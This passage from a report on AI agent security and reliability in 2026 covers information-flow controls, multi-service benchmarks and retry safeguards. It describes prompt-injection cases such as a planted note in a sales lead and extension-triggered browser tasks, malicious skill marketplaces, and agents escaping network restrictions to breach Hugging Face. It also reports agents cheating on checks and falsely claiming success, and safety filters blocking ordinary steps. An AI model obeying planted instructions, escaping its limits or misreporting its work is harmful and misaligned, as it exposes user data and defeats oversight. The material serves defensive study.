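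### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft researchers took a different approach with Fides, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The Fides planner takes one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, while the software keeps two labels on its context. The integrity label records whether the planner has read anything untrusted, and the confidentiality label records how sensitive that context is. *SPA* (2026), which builds on this work, explains that the software combines the labels of everything the planner has read and blocks any tool call that the combined labels rule out.

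With lists of permitted readers, the combining rule is an intersection:

readers(output) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ …

Only the company's staff and Harlow may read Harlow's transcript, and only staff and a second customer may read that customer's transcript. Once a model has both transcripts in its context, the software has to block an email to either customer, because only staff may read both. The same would happen to all six of the sales manager's emails if one model read all six transcripts first. Christodorescu and colleagues call this label explosion and regard it as an open problem, because nobody can yet reliably tell which input affected which part of a model's output.

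CaMeL avoids it in the sales manager's job by showing the quarantined model one transcript at a time. Fides can store a result in a variable without showing it to the planner, so the planner's own labels don't change.

### Successors and products in 2026

Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to find a bad plan before the agent runs any of it. Their simplest example has three lines: read a Slack channel, have the quarantined model extract Bob's email address, and send a message to that address. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of every path it could take and tests the map against rules such as:

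AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "in every state on every path", so the rule requires a trusted recipient for every direct message. Bob's address came from a channel where other people write, so CaMeLoT rejects the plan and reports which path broke the rule so that the planner can try again. Rules can also specify the order of steps, so the sales manager's company could require the recipient check before any draft. But CaMeL's own check still has to handle rules that depend on facts available only while the agent runs, such as who can currently open a shared file.

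Other projects try to recover some of the lost usefulness. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Prudentia, which plans around the policies from the start and treats permission to trust data separately from approval to act. When a rule blocks the current path, APPA moves work into isolated branches so the agent can continue without dropping the restrictions on its data. For web browsing, *SPIDES* (2026) relies on labels that a site's operator puts on parts of a page. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) introduces COBRA, which uses approved maps of a site's operations to limit what an agent can do there. The paper leaves open how a planner that can't see the screen should recover when something unexpected happens.

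Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of Fides in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, on 20 May. Fides labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels carry over through tool calls. Two levels of confidentiality are coarse for the sales manager's job, because a promise to Harlow is private but Harlow may read it. A developer would probably have to add an exception or ask the manager to approve each email. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for its coding agent and for MCP, and lists fewer interruptions for the user among the benefits.

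Redpanda, a data software company, enforces limits at the tools and does not restrict the planner. The owner of the data sets the most that any agent may reach, and the rules for a particular agent can only narrow that. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version of the company's production system on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow with four models. With the limits in place, the share of tasks that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. The test left out human approval and controls on changes to data, so it doesn't show how a complete set of limits would affect that share.

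### Flexibility and better-trained models

Critics can object that these limits remove what made a general agent attractive. If the sales manager says "do whatever the customer asks in ticket 4471", the steps are in the ticket, and a planner that never reads it can't plan them. Christodorescu and colleagues accept that agents often have to act on instructions in data, for instance when they learn to use an API from its documentation. They suggest narrow exceptions that an authorized person or policy grants for a stated purpose. Someone still has to decide on each exception, and a company with 200 connectors would need many.

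The weekly renewal job, by contrast, has much the same steps every Monday. A fixed plan would hardly hinder it, as long as the plan covered mismatched names and missing transcripts.

Training has also made models much harder to fool, which weakens the claim that outside limits are indispensable. In 949 attempts by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 never carried out an attack, even with no protection. Anthropic trusts its safeguards enough that it made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several plans, as Willison reported in 2026. In auto mode, a model assesses the agent's actions, though permission rules still apply. If attacks already fail, it is hard to justify giving up even 6 tasks in 112 to stop them.

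Limits outside the model can fail too, and stronger models may be better at finding the gaps. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with some safeguards off, got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software. The agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without direction from an outside attacker. Christodorescu and colleagues attribute this to incomplete limits, since the shared service could make unchecked internet requests on the agents' behalf. That diagnosis is reasonable, but the incident also shows how hard it is to check every route out of a large system.

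### What a guarantee adds to a low attack rate

An attack success rate covers only the attacks that testers tried, and an attacker can try others. Willison considers a filter that stops 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5% per attempt, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

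None of 949 attack attempts against GPT-5.5 succeeded, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4% for attacks of that sort. At that rate, 500 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who keeps sending the same text may keep failing, but one who learns from each failure could do better than this calculation suggests.

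A limit outside the model doesn't weaken with repeated attempts. An email tool that refuses any recipient who isn't allowed to read the text will refuse the five-hundredth attempt as it did the first, provided the policy is right, the interpreter has no bugs and every email goes through the check. Engineers can test those conditions directly, but they can't list every sentence that might mislead a model.

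Christodorescu and colleagues add that people can read a policy and use it to explain a refusal. A company can also tighten a policy without undoing earlier protection, because forbidding one more recipient never permits another. A newly trained model, by contrast, might resist most attacks better and still fail against one that its predecessor resisted. However, a policy covers little. The recipient rule does not stop a false promise in a draft to the right customer, which only a better model or an attentive manager would catch.

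Model developers also recommend outside limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams that a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent may take, and that they must keep the agent's tasks within permitted bounds. For the sales manager's agent, the company that chose the four connectors must set those bounds, because no single vendor's policy covers all four.

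## How reliably agents finish tasks that span several services

Hard limits can stop the sales manager's agent from emailing a stranger, but they can't make it find all six large accounts. That depends on the agent's reliability, which has three parts: finishing a job once, finishing it every time it is asked, and reporting truthfully when it has failed. An agent can do one of these and not the others. For example, it might prepare six correct emails one Monday and only five the next, but tell the manager both times that it had prepared one for every customer.

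### How small error rates add up

If each step of a job succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent finishes a 50-step job without a mistake 60.5% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9%, it does so 95.1% of the time. At 99%, the sales manager's 26 calls would all succeed on about 77% of Mondays.

The same formula applies to repeated jobs. An agent that completes a job 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸ = 43% chance of completing it on eight Mondays in a row, so it will more likely than not fail at least once within two months.

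Real steps affect one another, though, partly because agents can fix some of their mistakes. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong but fixes half of those mistakes has an effective success rate of 99.5% per step, and finishes 50 steps 78% of the time. If it fixes nine out of ten, its effective success rate rises to 99.9% per step. Mistakes that produce an error message, such as a badly written date, are easier to fix. If the agent looks up the wrong Harlow, the database returns a valid record with no sign of a mistake. Badhe and colleagues report that agents are especially prone to early mistakes of this kind, which then spread into later steps. The agents rarely recheck the early step, and may instead loop until they run out of turns.

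Mistakes also cluster. If the agent misreads what "large account" means, it may get all six emails wrong. For a given error rate per step, clustering makes a flawless job more likely than the formula gives, but the jobs that do go wrong contain more mistakes on average.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models three tries at each of 750 tasks and counted a task as solved only if all three tries succeeded. This measure, called pass^3, comes from tau-bench, a 2024 test that compares the final state of a database with the correct one. The best model solved 51% of tasks. The strongest models scored 7 to 8 points higher on a single attempt, which puts the best at about 58%. If it had an independent 58% chance on every try at every task, it would have solved only about 20% of tasks all three times. Most of its failures must therefore come from particular tasks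 that it fails repeatedly.

If the sales manager reruns a failed job, it may well fail again. But a job that has worked on three Mondays is more likely to work on the fourth than the formula implies, as long as the tickets and accounts look much the same.

### A test built like an office job

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) is the current test that most resembles the sales manager's request. It bases its tasks on workflows that customers run on Zapier, an automation company. Each task sets up a small simulated company with customer records, inboxes, spreadsheets and calendars, and gives the agent one request. The agent has one tool that searches the descriptions of about 500 API endpoints and another that sends requests to them. It can't ask questions. When it stops, a program checks the data in the simulated company, not the agent's closing message. The agent gets no credit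 unless every check passes.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes one task in full. A company has closed a deal with Meridian Corp, and the agent must mark it as won and tell the right team, stating the value in dollars. It has to get through the following:

1. The customer database holds three deals with nearly identical names, and only one of them is Meridian Corp's.
2. A spreadsheet gives two exchange rates for the euro, 1.10 from 10 January and 1.30 from 25 January. The newer rate applies, so the €120,000 deal is worth $156,000.
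3. Another sheet lists the customer as mid-market in December and as enterprise in January.
4. The rule about which team to tell is in an email that the request doesn't mention. Enterprise deals go to the executive team, and any account with a serious open support case needs a second notice.
5. There is such a case, but it sits under the parent company's account.

Three checks test whether the agent updated the right deal and sent the two notices. Three more test whether it sent nothing to the teams a careless agent would have picked, so an agent also can't pass by emailing everyone.

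On the latest leaderboard, which includes models from November 2026, the best score is 68% in both marketing and operations, 65% in finance, 59% in sales, 46% in support and 43% in human resources. Google's Gemini 4 models lead everywhere except human resources, where GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead, so no single model achieves all of these scores. Zapier says that a model's score usually varies by less than 1% between runs, but the score is an average over hundreds of tasks, and the result on any one task can still change.

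Agents fail in ways that new colleagues also do. They give up when the first search finds nothing, or look only where the data should be, such as the customer database, when it is in a spreadsheet. They process part of a list and summarize it as if they had finished, and they paraphrase text that they should have copied exactly.

No one in AutomationBench answers an agent's questions partway through a task, as the sales manager could, so these scores probably understate how well a supervised agent would perform. They are a better guide to how an agent would perform running unattended overnight.

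Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ran the same kind of tasks independently in July (*Announcing AutomationBench-AA*, 2026). It separated nearly 12,000 checks into objectives and guardrails. A guardrail is a business rule that is already met when the task starts and that the agent must not break, such as keeping the win notice away from the wrong team. Every model broke some guardrails, from an average of 0.46 per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of the objectives but scored 48.6% once broken guardrails counted against it, which was the best score at the time.

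In July, finance was the hardest area. Models completed about a third of its objectives, compared with about 60% in support and operations. By November, the best finance score was well above the best support score. The July figures average over all models, while the November scores are for the best model on complete tasks. Even so, a company that ruled out finance work because of the July result has reason to reconsider.

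Safety filters can also interrupt ordinary work. When Zapier tested Claude Fable 5.1, the model's filter blocked steps in 260 of 657 tasks (about 40%), and Claude Opus 5 carried out those steps instead. If a company relies on one model and has no plan for blocked steps, the job will stop partway through.

### Other tests with several services

Several other tests from 2026 use different services and different rules for success. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) connects agents to real MCP servers and offers them a mix of useful and irrelevant tools. *DynamicMCPBench* records what live servers returned to a successful agent, then replays those responses so that every model faces the same conditions. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting service from the Chinese company Tencent.

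| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | More than 600, in 47 simulated apps | Every check on the final data passes | 43% to 68%, by business area |
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000, on 36 real servers | A judge accepts the result | 83.6% |
| DynamicMCPBench | 750, on 121 recorded servers | The agent produces the required effects, three times out of three | 51% |
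| E-Bench | 323, each within one product | The final database matches the correct one | 73.8% on average, under 60% for three out of three |

MCP-Atlas has the highest scores and the shortest jobs, at three to six tool calls each. Its best score in February was 62.3%, from Claude Opus 4.5. Later scores are not directly comparable because Scale AI, the data company that runs the test, changed it in April. The company improved the judge, began retrying calls that failed for temporary reasons, and replaced the limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. It then rescored all the listed models.

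Agents finish fewer tasks when the chain of tools is longer. The length of a chain is the number of calls that have to wait for an earlier result. In DynamicMCPBench, the 24 models together solved 39% of tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools, 23% of those that needed three or four, and 13% of those that needed five or more. The sales manager's job has a chain of six (search tickets, look up companies, find the renewal call, read it, write the draft, send it), so it belongs to the hardest group, although many of its 26 calls could run side by side. Success rates were about 14% for tasks that required choosing between servers or using several together, and about 40% for tasks that only required telling similar tools apart.

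The models called the right tool on the wrong server in only 0.2% of runs, so their difficulty was mostly in putting steps together. The main test gave each model the tools it needed plus a few distractors. When the models had to find the needed tools in the full catalogue of 1,168, their scores fell by 16 to 23 points.

The DynamicMCPBench scores are probably too low in absolute terms. The replay returns an error when an agent takes a sensible route that the recorded agent didn't. In 104 of the 750 tasks, even the recorded solution failed to reproduce the required effects, and excluding those tasks raises every model's score by about six points. Human reviewers agreed with about 95% of the automatic scorer's passes but only 74% of all its verdicts, so the scorer tends to reject good work. The 24 models also include small ones that run on a single graphics processor, and leading companies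 have since released stronger models.

E-Bench tasks need only one service, so a built-in AI feature would face the same kind of job. Even so, the best model, Kimi-K3, averaged only 73.8%. When agents could also write and run code, the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose but stayed below 70%. In 197 of the 323 tasks, the agent has to collect a complete set of records before it acts. If the help desk returns 25 tickets at a time, an agent that reads only one page will miss 15 of the manager's 40 tickets without getting an error message.

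*MCP-Persona* (2026) tests models on simulated personal apps. Most models did best on email, where the operations are simple and largely independent. Among tasks within a single service, they did worst at navigating and editing long documents. No model reached 50% overall. *The Tool Decathlon* has fewer tasks, 108 across 32 applications, but each takes about 20 turns. GPT-5.4 completed 54.6% of them in March, before this year's later models came out.

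None of these tests gives an outside agent and a vendor's built-in assistant the same job, so they don't show which is more reliable. But keeping an agent inside one product probably wouldn't solve the problem, because incomplete reading and wrong decisions occur there too.

### What skills add

An agent may fail because nobody has told it how the company works. In the Meridian task, the agent has to find an old email that contains the rule about notifying teams. A company could put that rule in a skill instead.

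In SkillsBench, a February 2026 test of how much skills help, Jiang and colleagues report that skills people wrote and checked raised the share of tasks agents completed by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. A smaller model with good skills could outperform a larger model without any, which could lower costs for companies that pay by the token.

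According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) site, the database company Supabase found that an agent without the company's skill wrote a working view that exposed private data. A view in Postgres, the database system Supabase uses, is a saved query that people can read like a table. Supabase lets customers restrict which rows each user may see, but a view ignores those restrictions unless its author adds a particular setting. An agent with the skill looked up the current documentation and added the setting without being asked.

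Supabase then compared three setups on database changes and security checks. Agents with neither tools nor skills never met the security requirements. Agents with tools alone could do much more, but they guessed which tools to combine and often ignored the one for searching the documentation. Agents with both succeeded on all the security-critical tasks. That perfect score is less informative than the ignored search tool, because Supabase was testing its own skill on problems it already knew about and AAIF doesn't report the number of tasks. The agents that ignored the search tool already had access to the right answer but needed an instruction to look for it.

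A skill that a model writes for itself often lacks this kind of information. If the model has not learned that views ignore the restrictions, its instructions for writing views will omit this. Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor results to advice that was wrong or too specific. Suppose the sales manager's agent completes the job on a Monday when the company names happen to match, then saves its method as a skill. The skill might include an instruction to match customers by name. The agent would then make the same mistake with Harlow every week, whereas it might sometimes have caught the mistake without the skill.

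Testing a skill before saving it should catch some of this. Voyager, a research agent that plays Minecraft, saves a method only after it has worked in the game. One successful Monday run is a weaker test, because it shows only that the method worked on that week's customers. Someone who knows the procedure could add missing cases, such as an account with no renewal call on record, in a few minutes.

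The gain from skills in SkillsBench also depends on the agent having the right skill available. Kassis and colleagues' study of a research library cites an experiment in which agents had to pick skills from a large, unsorted collection, and their scores fell towards those of agents with no skills. In the study's own library, the median skill description is only 67 tokens long, which gives an agent little information for choosing a skill.

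Han and colleagues found that several models in Claude Code open a relevant skill in fewer than half of their tasks. If a skill adds 16.2 points when the agent reads it and nothing otherwise, an agent that opens it 40% of the time gains about 6.5 points on average. Opening a wrong skill could reduce that gain further. For a weekly job such as the renewal round-up, the manager can avoid the problem by naming the skill in the request, which Kassis and colleagues recommend to their own users.

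Skills help less where the service already corrects the agent. Kassis and colleagues also cite a new analysis of a cybersecurity experiment in which the benefit of skills disappeared. The proposed explanation is that the tools returned strictly checked, well-organized results, which gave the agent the same information a skill would have. Strong models also leave less room for improvement, since a model that already completes every task cannot do better with a skill. A company should therefore compare results with and without a skill on its own tasks, and repeat the comparison when it changes models.

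### When a service fails halfway through

Most of the tests described so far run on simulated or recorded services, and MCP-Atlas now retries temporary failures for the agent. Real services go down, limit how many requests they accept and sometimes lose a reply. Programmers have standard remedies for these problems, but an agent adds a difficulty because it decides for itself what to do after an error.

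Suppose the sales manager's company uses an email service that lets agents send up to five messages a minute. The agent has written six drafts and starts to send them.

1. The first three messages go out, and the agent gets a confirmation for each.
2. The fourth, to Harlow, also goes out, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives.
3. The agent's software reports a timeout. The agent can't tell whether the message failed or only the reply did.
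4. The agent tries again, and Harlow gets a second copy.
5. The service has now sent five messages and refuses the next request. The agent gives up, and two customers get nothing.

Four of the six customers have heard from the company, one of them twice. If the manager simply restarts the job, the agent may write to all six.

An idempotency key prevents the duplicate. The sender attaches this label, such as "2026-11-30/harlow/renewal-follow-up", to an action, and the service stores it with the result. If another request has the same key, the service returns the stored result without repeating the action. With a key, step 4 in the example would have given the agent its missing confirmation and left room under the limit for one more message.

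An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the retry carries the same key as the original request. A model that makes up a new key for each call gets no protection, so ordinary code should build the key from facts that stay the same between retries, such as the account and the week. Services tend to delete keys after a while, so a retry the next day might still send a duplicate.

Not every service supports keys. If the service deletes a draft after sending it, sending by draft number offers some of the same protection, because a second attempt fails when the draft is gone. Otherwise, the agent should check whether the first write succeeded before repeating it. After the timeout, it could search the mailbox for a message to Harlow. Some services take a few seconds to list a new message, so an agent that searches too soon may find nothing and send another copy.

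The refusal in step 5 is simpler to fix. The agent's software can wait and try again, doubling the wait after each refusal (1 second, 2, 4, 8 and so on), or wait as long as the service specifies. The software should do this without calling the model, which might otherwise try to bypass the limit or stop after sending four of the six emails.

Partial completion is harder to fix. Inside one database, a program can group several changes into a transaction, and if one fails, the database cancels them all. The help desk, the customer database and the email service share no transaction. Suppose the agent must also note each email in the customer's record. If the note fails after the email has gone, nothing can recall the email, and a colleague who reads the record will think nobody has written to the customer.

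The best protection is to do everything reversible before anything irreversible. The agent should finish and check all six drafts before it sends the first, because it can still delete a draft. It also needs a list of intended actions, with the completed ones marked, so that a second run can continue where the first stopped. The list has to be in a file or a database, because the agent's software may drop old messages from the context window. If a mistake can't be undone, the procedure can specify a remedy, such as a short apology to a customer who got the same email twice.

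A dry run catches other mistakes. The agent does all the reading and planning, but the tools only report what each write would do. The manager can then see whether the agent plans to write to five customers, or to the wrong Harlow. A dry run doesn't predict a dropped connection, and the records may change before the real run, so the other remedies are still needed.

Changes to a service's interface can also break a job that has worked for months, sometimes without an error message, as when contract values change from yearly figures to totals. Kamiński and colleagues periodically rerun their test's recorded solutions on the live servers and mark the tasks whose results have changed. A company can do something similar with a few jobs whose answers it knows. If a question that returned six large accounts last quarter now returns nine, someone should check the database before the agent writes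 to anybody.

### Why a reported success needs a check

Agents often report that a task is done when it isn't. In Zapier's analysis of failed AutomationBench tasks, Claude Opus reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. These models are older than those now at the top of the leaderboard.

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 jobs and reports success on all 60, but also on 80% of the 40 it gets wrong. The manager receives 92 reports of success, and 32 of them, about a third, are false. An agent with the same success rate that reported every failure would be far more useful, since the manager would know which 40 jobs to do by hand.

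Many of these false reports are probably honest mistakes, like that of the agent that read one page of tickets and believed it had read them all. Some agents also cheat by making an unfinished job look finished. For instance, the renewal skill includes a script that checks the recipients, and an agent that couldn't get Harlow's address through the check might edit the script to accept anything.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, recorded the share of runs in which the agent cheated, and averaged the shares. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. Some of the results come from the tracker and others from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

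| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Three of the models come from Google, and their rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer is a poor guide to how often a model cheats. If a company gave its agent 50 comparable jobs a day, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about two in a five-day week, and Gemini 3.8 Flash on about 31 a day. Gray Swan's target is "very close to 0%" because agents get many chances to cheat each day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

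IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from a second test, CheatBench, made by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek were at 75% and Grok at 78%. Rates vary widely between models in both tests, but Opus 5.5 cheats nearly three times as often in one as in the other. The rate evidently depends on the scenarios, and neither figure can be used to predict how often an agent would cheat in the sales manager's job. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, says that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help.

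A company can check the result in the way AutomationBench does, by ignoring what the agent says and looking at the data. For the sales manager's drafts, a short program could do it:

```python
tickets = await search_tickets(opened_after="2026-11-30")
domains = {t["email"].split("@")[1] for t in tickets}
accounts = await look_up_by_domain(domains)
expected = sorted(a["contact"] for a in accounts
                  if a["contract_value"] >= 100_000)
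drafts = await list_drafts(created_after="2026-11-30")
found = sorted(d["to"] for d in drafts)
print("OK" if found == expected else (expected, found))
```

The comparison fails if a customer is missing, if one has two drafts, or if a draft is addressed to anybody else. It also fails if a large account has no renewal call on record, which the manager would want to know about anyway. The program has to fetch the tickets and accounts itself, because if it reused the agent's list of six companies, it would approve any list the agent gave it. It should also match companies by something more dependable than their names, since a name comparison would miss Harlow just as the agent might. The agent must not be able to edit the program.

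The program can't verify that the promises in the emails are real. A second model could compare each draft with its transcript, but it might misread the same sentence, especially if both models came from the same developer. The renewal skill therefore requires a timestamp with every promise, so the manager can listen to that part of the recording. This check takes perhaps a minute per promise, much less time than writing the emails from scratch, and is the only part of the job left to a person.

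## How often hostile content and malicious skills redirect connected agents

The sales manager's checking program compares the drafts with the expected recipients, so it would still print "OK" if a planted instruction had also led the agent to look up accounts that nobody asked about. Such an instruction can reach the agent through the content it reads, connector descriptions, or an installed skill.

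### Text from outsiders

An agent that reads a company's records is exposed to hostile content from anyone who can write in them. Many companies fill part of their customer database from web forms, so outsiders may be able to write in the sales manager's database too, even though it looks safer than the tickets and transcripts.

Reco, a security vendor, planted a note in a sales lead and asked a Salesforce agent running on Anthropic's Fable to write a follow-up message from that record. The agent followed the note and looked up another company's deals, although it had been instructed to treat text in records as data. The lookup sent nothing out, but it put the other company's deals in the context window of an agent that was about to write to a customer. This single example from a vendor shows that such an attack can work, but it doesn't show how often.

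Other software on the user's computer can also redirect an agent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a finding by the vendor Manifold Security that any installed browser extension could start Claude for Chrome's built-in tasks without the user's involvement. The assistant would then read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, silently if the user had let it act without asking.

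### Injection rates for 2026 models

AgentDojo (2024), the best-known early test of planted instructions, hid them in the results of an agent's tool calls. Badhe and Tiwari (2026) point out in *Agent Skill Security* that it tests a single agent with a fixed set of tools. Anthropic has since used harder tests from Gray Swan. Claude models came to resist nearly every attack in the first, the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. TechFeed reports that Anthropic and Gray Swan then built a replacement with the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

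The replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. It has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in which agents write code, call tools or operate a screen, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. Most of the figures come from the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's safety report on that model, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The Fable 5 figure comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

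| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic helped build the benchmark and published the comparison, in which its own models take the first five places. Its involvement may explain some of the eightfold difference between the best Claude model and the best rival, but probably not all of it. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the same test.

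GPT-5.5's score is surprising because the same model resisted all 949 attacks in the CaMeL experiments of Peters-Gill and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that the attacks differ in strength. TechFeed describes the IPI attacks as working in many situations, so they are a harder test than most planted text. A low rate on one set of attacks is therefore weak evidence about the rate on another.

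OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6 Sol vary in the same way. NeuralTrust, which sells security software for agents, reads the system card as giving a robustness score of 1.000 for attacks through connectors and 0.910 for attacks through function calls. A perfect score is less reassuring if the attacks were already known. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents and found that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 only on connectors, with known attacks, and reported a single score. Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3, and Meta relied on AgentDojo for its Llama models. Anthropic covered four settings and showed how attack success rose with the number of attempts.

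ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a summary by a German consultancy, reports that OpenAI's next-generation model failed against 8.5% of attacks placed in documents, email attachments, web pages or database entries. The model resisted 99.99% of attacks typed directly to it. Claude Opus 5 failed against 4.8% of the indirect attacks, more than twice its 15-attempt rate on the IPI benchmark, so the two tests must measure different things. The comparison still suggests that GPT-6 Astra has narrowed the gap with Claude.

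How often attacks succeed also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A rate measured on code is therefore a poor guide for a company that plans to let an agent click through websites.

### What an attacker gains by trying again

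Suppose someone with a customer account files one ticket a week containing planted text, and the sales manager's agent reads it each Monday. On the IPI benchmark, a single attempt succeeds against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 1 − 0.998¹⁵ = 3.0% chance of at least one success in 15 weeks. The measured rate for 15 attempts is 2.0%.

The formula overestimates because failures cluster in some scenarios, where every attempt fails no matter how many are made. The difference is clearer in older results for Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

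| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Even with clustering, a success rate that looked tolerable for one attempt became a better-than-even chance of a break-in after 100. In the screen-operating test, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% over 200. Newer models start from much lower rates, so an attacker needs many more tries, but each try can be a support ticket, which is free to send.

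Attackers who don't care which companies they breach can also spread their attempts over many targets, so even a low success rate could be enough for them. Suppose a thousand companies run an agent like the sales manager's, and an attacker sends each of them 15 tickets. At the IPI rates, about 20 companies would lose data if all thousand used Opus 5, and about 200 if all used GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures assume attacks as strong as the benchmark's, and most planted text will be weaker. An attacker who files tickets also gets little feedback, because they can't tell a failed attempt from an unread ticket.

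### Descriptions that connectors supply

Agents generally trust the tool descriptions that a server sends, and even CaMeL's planner reads them. A company that connects a server therefore has to trust whoever runs it for as long as it stays connected, because a remote server can send a different description the next time the host fetches its tool list.

The usual consequence is that the agent picks the wrong tool and gives it data. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which misleading tool documents steered agents towards tools the attacker had chosen. Badhe and Tiwari list other ways to mislead an agent that is choosing a tool, such as inventing ratings and certificates or understating the permissions the tool uses. The agent can do little to check such claims because it usually chooses from descriptions, without seeing how the tool behaves.

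Suppose the sales manager's company added a fifth connector, a free tool from an unknown developer, and the tool's description exaggerated its purpose. The agent might send the tool the names and contract values of the six large accounts.

The risk varies widely between connectors. A help desk vendor's own server adds little risk because the vendor already holds the tickets, but an unofficial server for the same help desk gives another party access to them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that people typically install MCP servers straight from public code repositories, without mandatory review, and that a server running on the user's machine may have the same access as the user.

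### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

Someone who installs a skill from a marketplace trusts its author, anyone who might take over the author's account, and every outside page or software package the skill relies on. In early 2026, attackers exploited this trust on a large scale at ClawHub, the main marketplace for the open agent OpenClaw.

Li and colleagues describe ClawHavoc, a campaign that spread malicious skills through ClawHub. The security company Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January and disclosed the attack on 1 February. By 5 February, a second team had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. An account only had to be a week old to publish. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts, and one skill reached the top of its category. Jiang and colleagues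 report that the skills stole API keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials.

Cisco, which sells security products, gave a lower count in March of just over 800 malicious skills, or about 20% of the marketplace. The two counts probably differ in date and method. By either count, ClawHub had a much higher share of malicious skills than most marketplaces seem to have.

A second campaign ran throughout July on skills.sh. Zenity Labs, the vendor that reported it, counted more than 1.7 million installs of a skill that collected passwords and keys from developers' machines and automated build systems. That figure probably overstates the number of victims, since one build system can install a skill many times and attackers inflate such counts to attract users. The marketplace and code hosts removed the skill within twelve hours of hearing about it, but copies remained on other sites and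 on users' machines, and the skill format has no way to recall them.

Uninstalling a malicious skill may not undo its effects. A skill that can write files can change the standing instructions an agent reads at the start of every session, and those changes remain after the skill is removed.

The sales manager's company can avoid most of these problems by writing its own renewal skill.

### What large scans found

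Three scans of public skills produced very different percentages because they looked for different things. Li and colleagues report two of them, and *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third, which looked for confirmed malicious skills.

| What the scan looked for | Skills collected | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| At least one security weakness | 42,447 | 26.1% |
| Instructions fetched from an outside source that could change | 142,836 | 12.5% |
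| Malice confirmed by running the skill | 98,380 | 0.16% (157 skills) |

A skill can have a weakness without being malicious. For example, its author may have given it too much access or not pinned the version of a package it uses. The 157 skills in the last row did something harmful when researchers ran them. This is the most reliable count, but it is a minimum because a malicious skill can behave well during a test.

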